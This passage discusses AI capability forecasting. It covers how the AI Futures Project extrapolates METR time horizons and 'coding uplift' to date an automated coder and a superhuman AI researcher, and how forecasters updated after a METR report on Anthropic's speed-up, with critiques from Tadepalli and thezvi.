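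### How the AI Futures Project treats trends and breaks

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind, extends the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling is easier than the one before. The forecasters acknowledge that benchmark trends sometimes break, but think it reasonable to extend this one for a few years.

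Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance of a change in slope. That would be close to the mixture above, with a change in slope instead of a jump. He was more concerned about the slope and shape of the existing curve. With his other settings unchanged, his forecast for the automated coder was 2034 with a plain exponential trend, five years later than with a curve that bends upwards. With a plain exponential and the recent doubling time of about four months, it was 2030.

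In December 2025 he also thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as RL used up the spare compute. In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time.

By August the forecasters wanted an alternative to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that u − 1 doubles every D months, which gives

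months to go = D · log₂((target u − 1) / (present u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x and a doubling time of 5 months, with a target of 20x. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to late 2027. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated doubling time less than the estimated level of uplift.

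Their overall forecasts leave a lot of room for a stall. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 90% date is 40 years after his median, while his 10% date is less than three years before it. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, ending in April 2030.

METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) because its figures imply that AI alone makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

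Forecasters extended several simple trends to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning a system that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a date before the end of 2027, as did extending the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates. Extrapolating researchers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

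They also filtered the results of their existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different parameters. They discarded futures without a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, and the median date in the rest was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later, because futures that fit both figures tend to have slower growth.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it treats the new estimate as certain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a large speed-up before reading a report of one. To raise that chance to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. If it were only five times as likely, the chance would rise to 17%. Lifland and colleagues used other evidence as well as the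 filtered model. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Apart from the filtered model, these methods extrapolate from recent data without representing a new paradigm as a separate event. Kokotajlo's 2025 remarks suggest a reason. He expected breakthroughs such as human-level continual learning to follow soon after AI began to speed up research dramatically, so a new paradigm would result from the present trend. The small forecast above can include this effect by multiplying the rate of breaks by the speed of research. At 1.7x, one break every 10 years becomes one every 6. The chance of a break within a year rises from 10% to 16%, and the median rises from 300 hours to about 320.

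Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but thinks people conclude too much from it. METR studied the automation of AI research, not whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every field. That step might require data that nobody can collect quickly. Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. If he is right, the new slope depends on how fast companies can keep adding that compute, and a forecaster should give more weight to the slower rows of the table.

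In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He suspects some forecasters are overreacting and others are only now taking in evidence that AI companies had already published. Small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically, so he rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.
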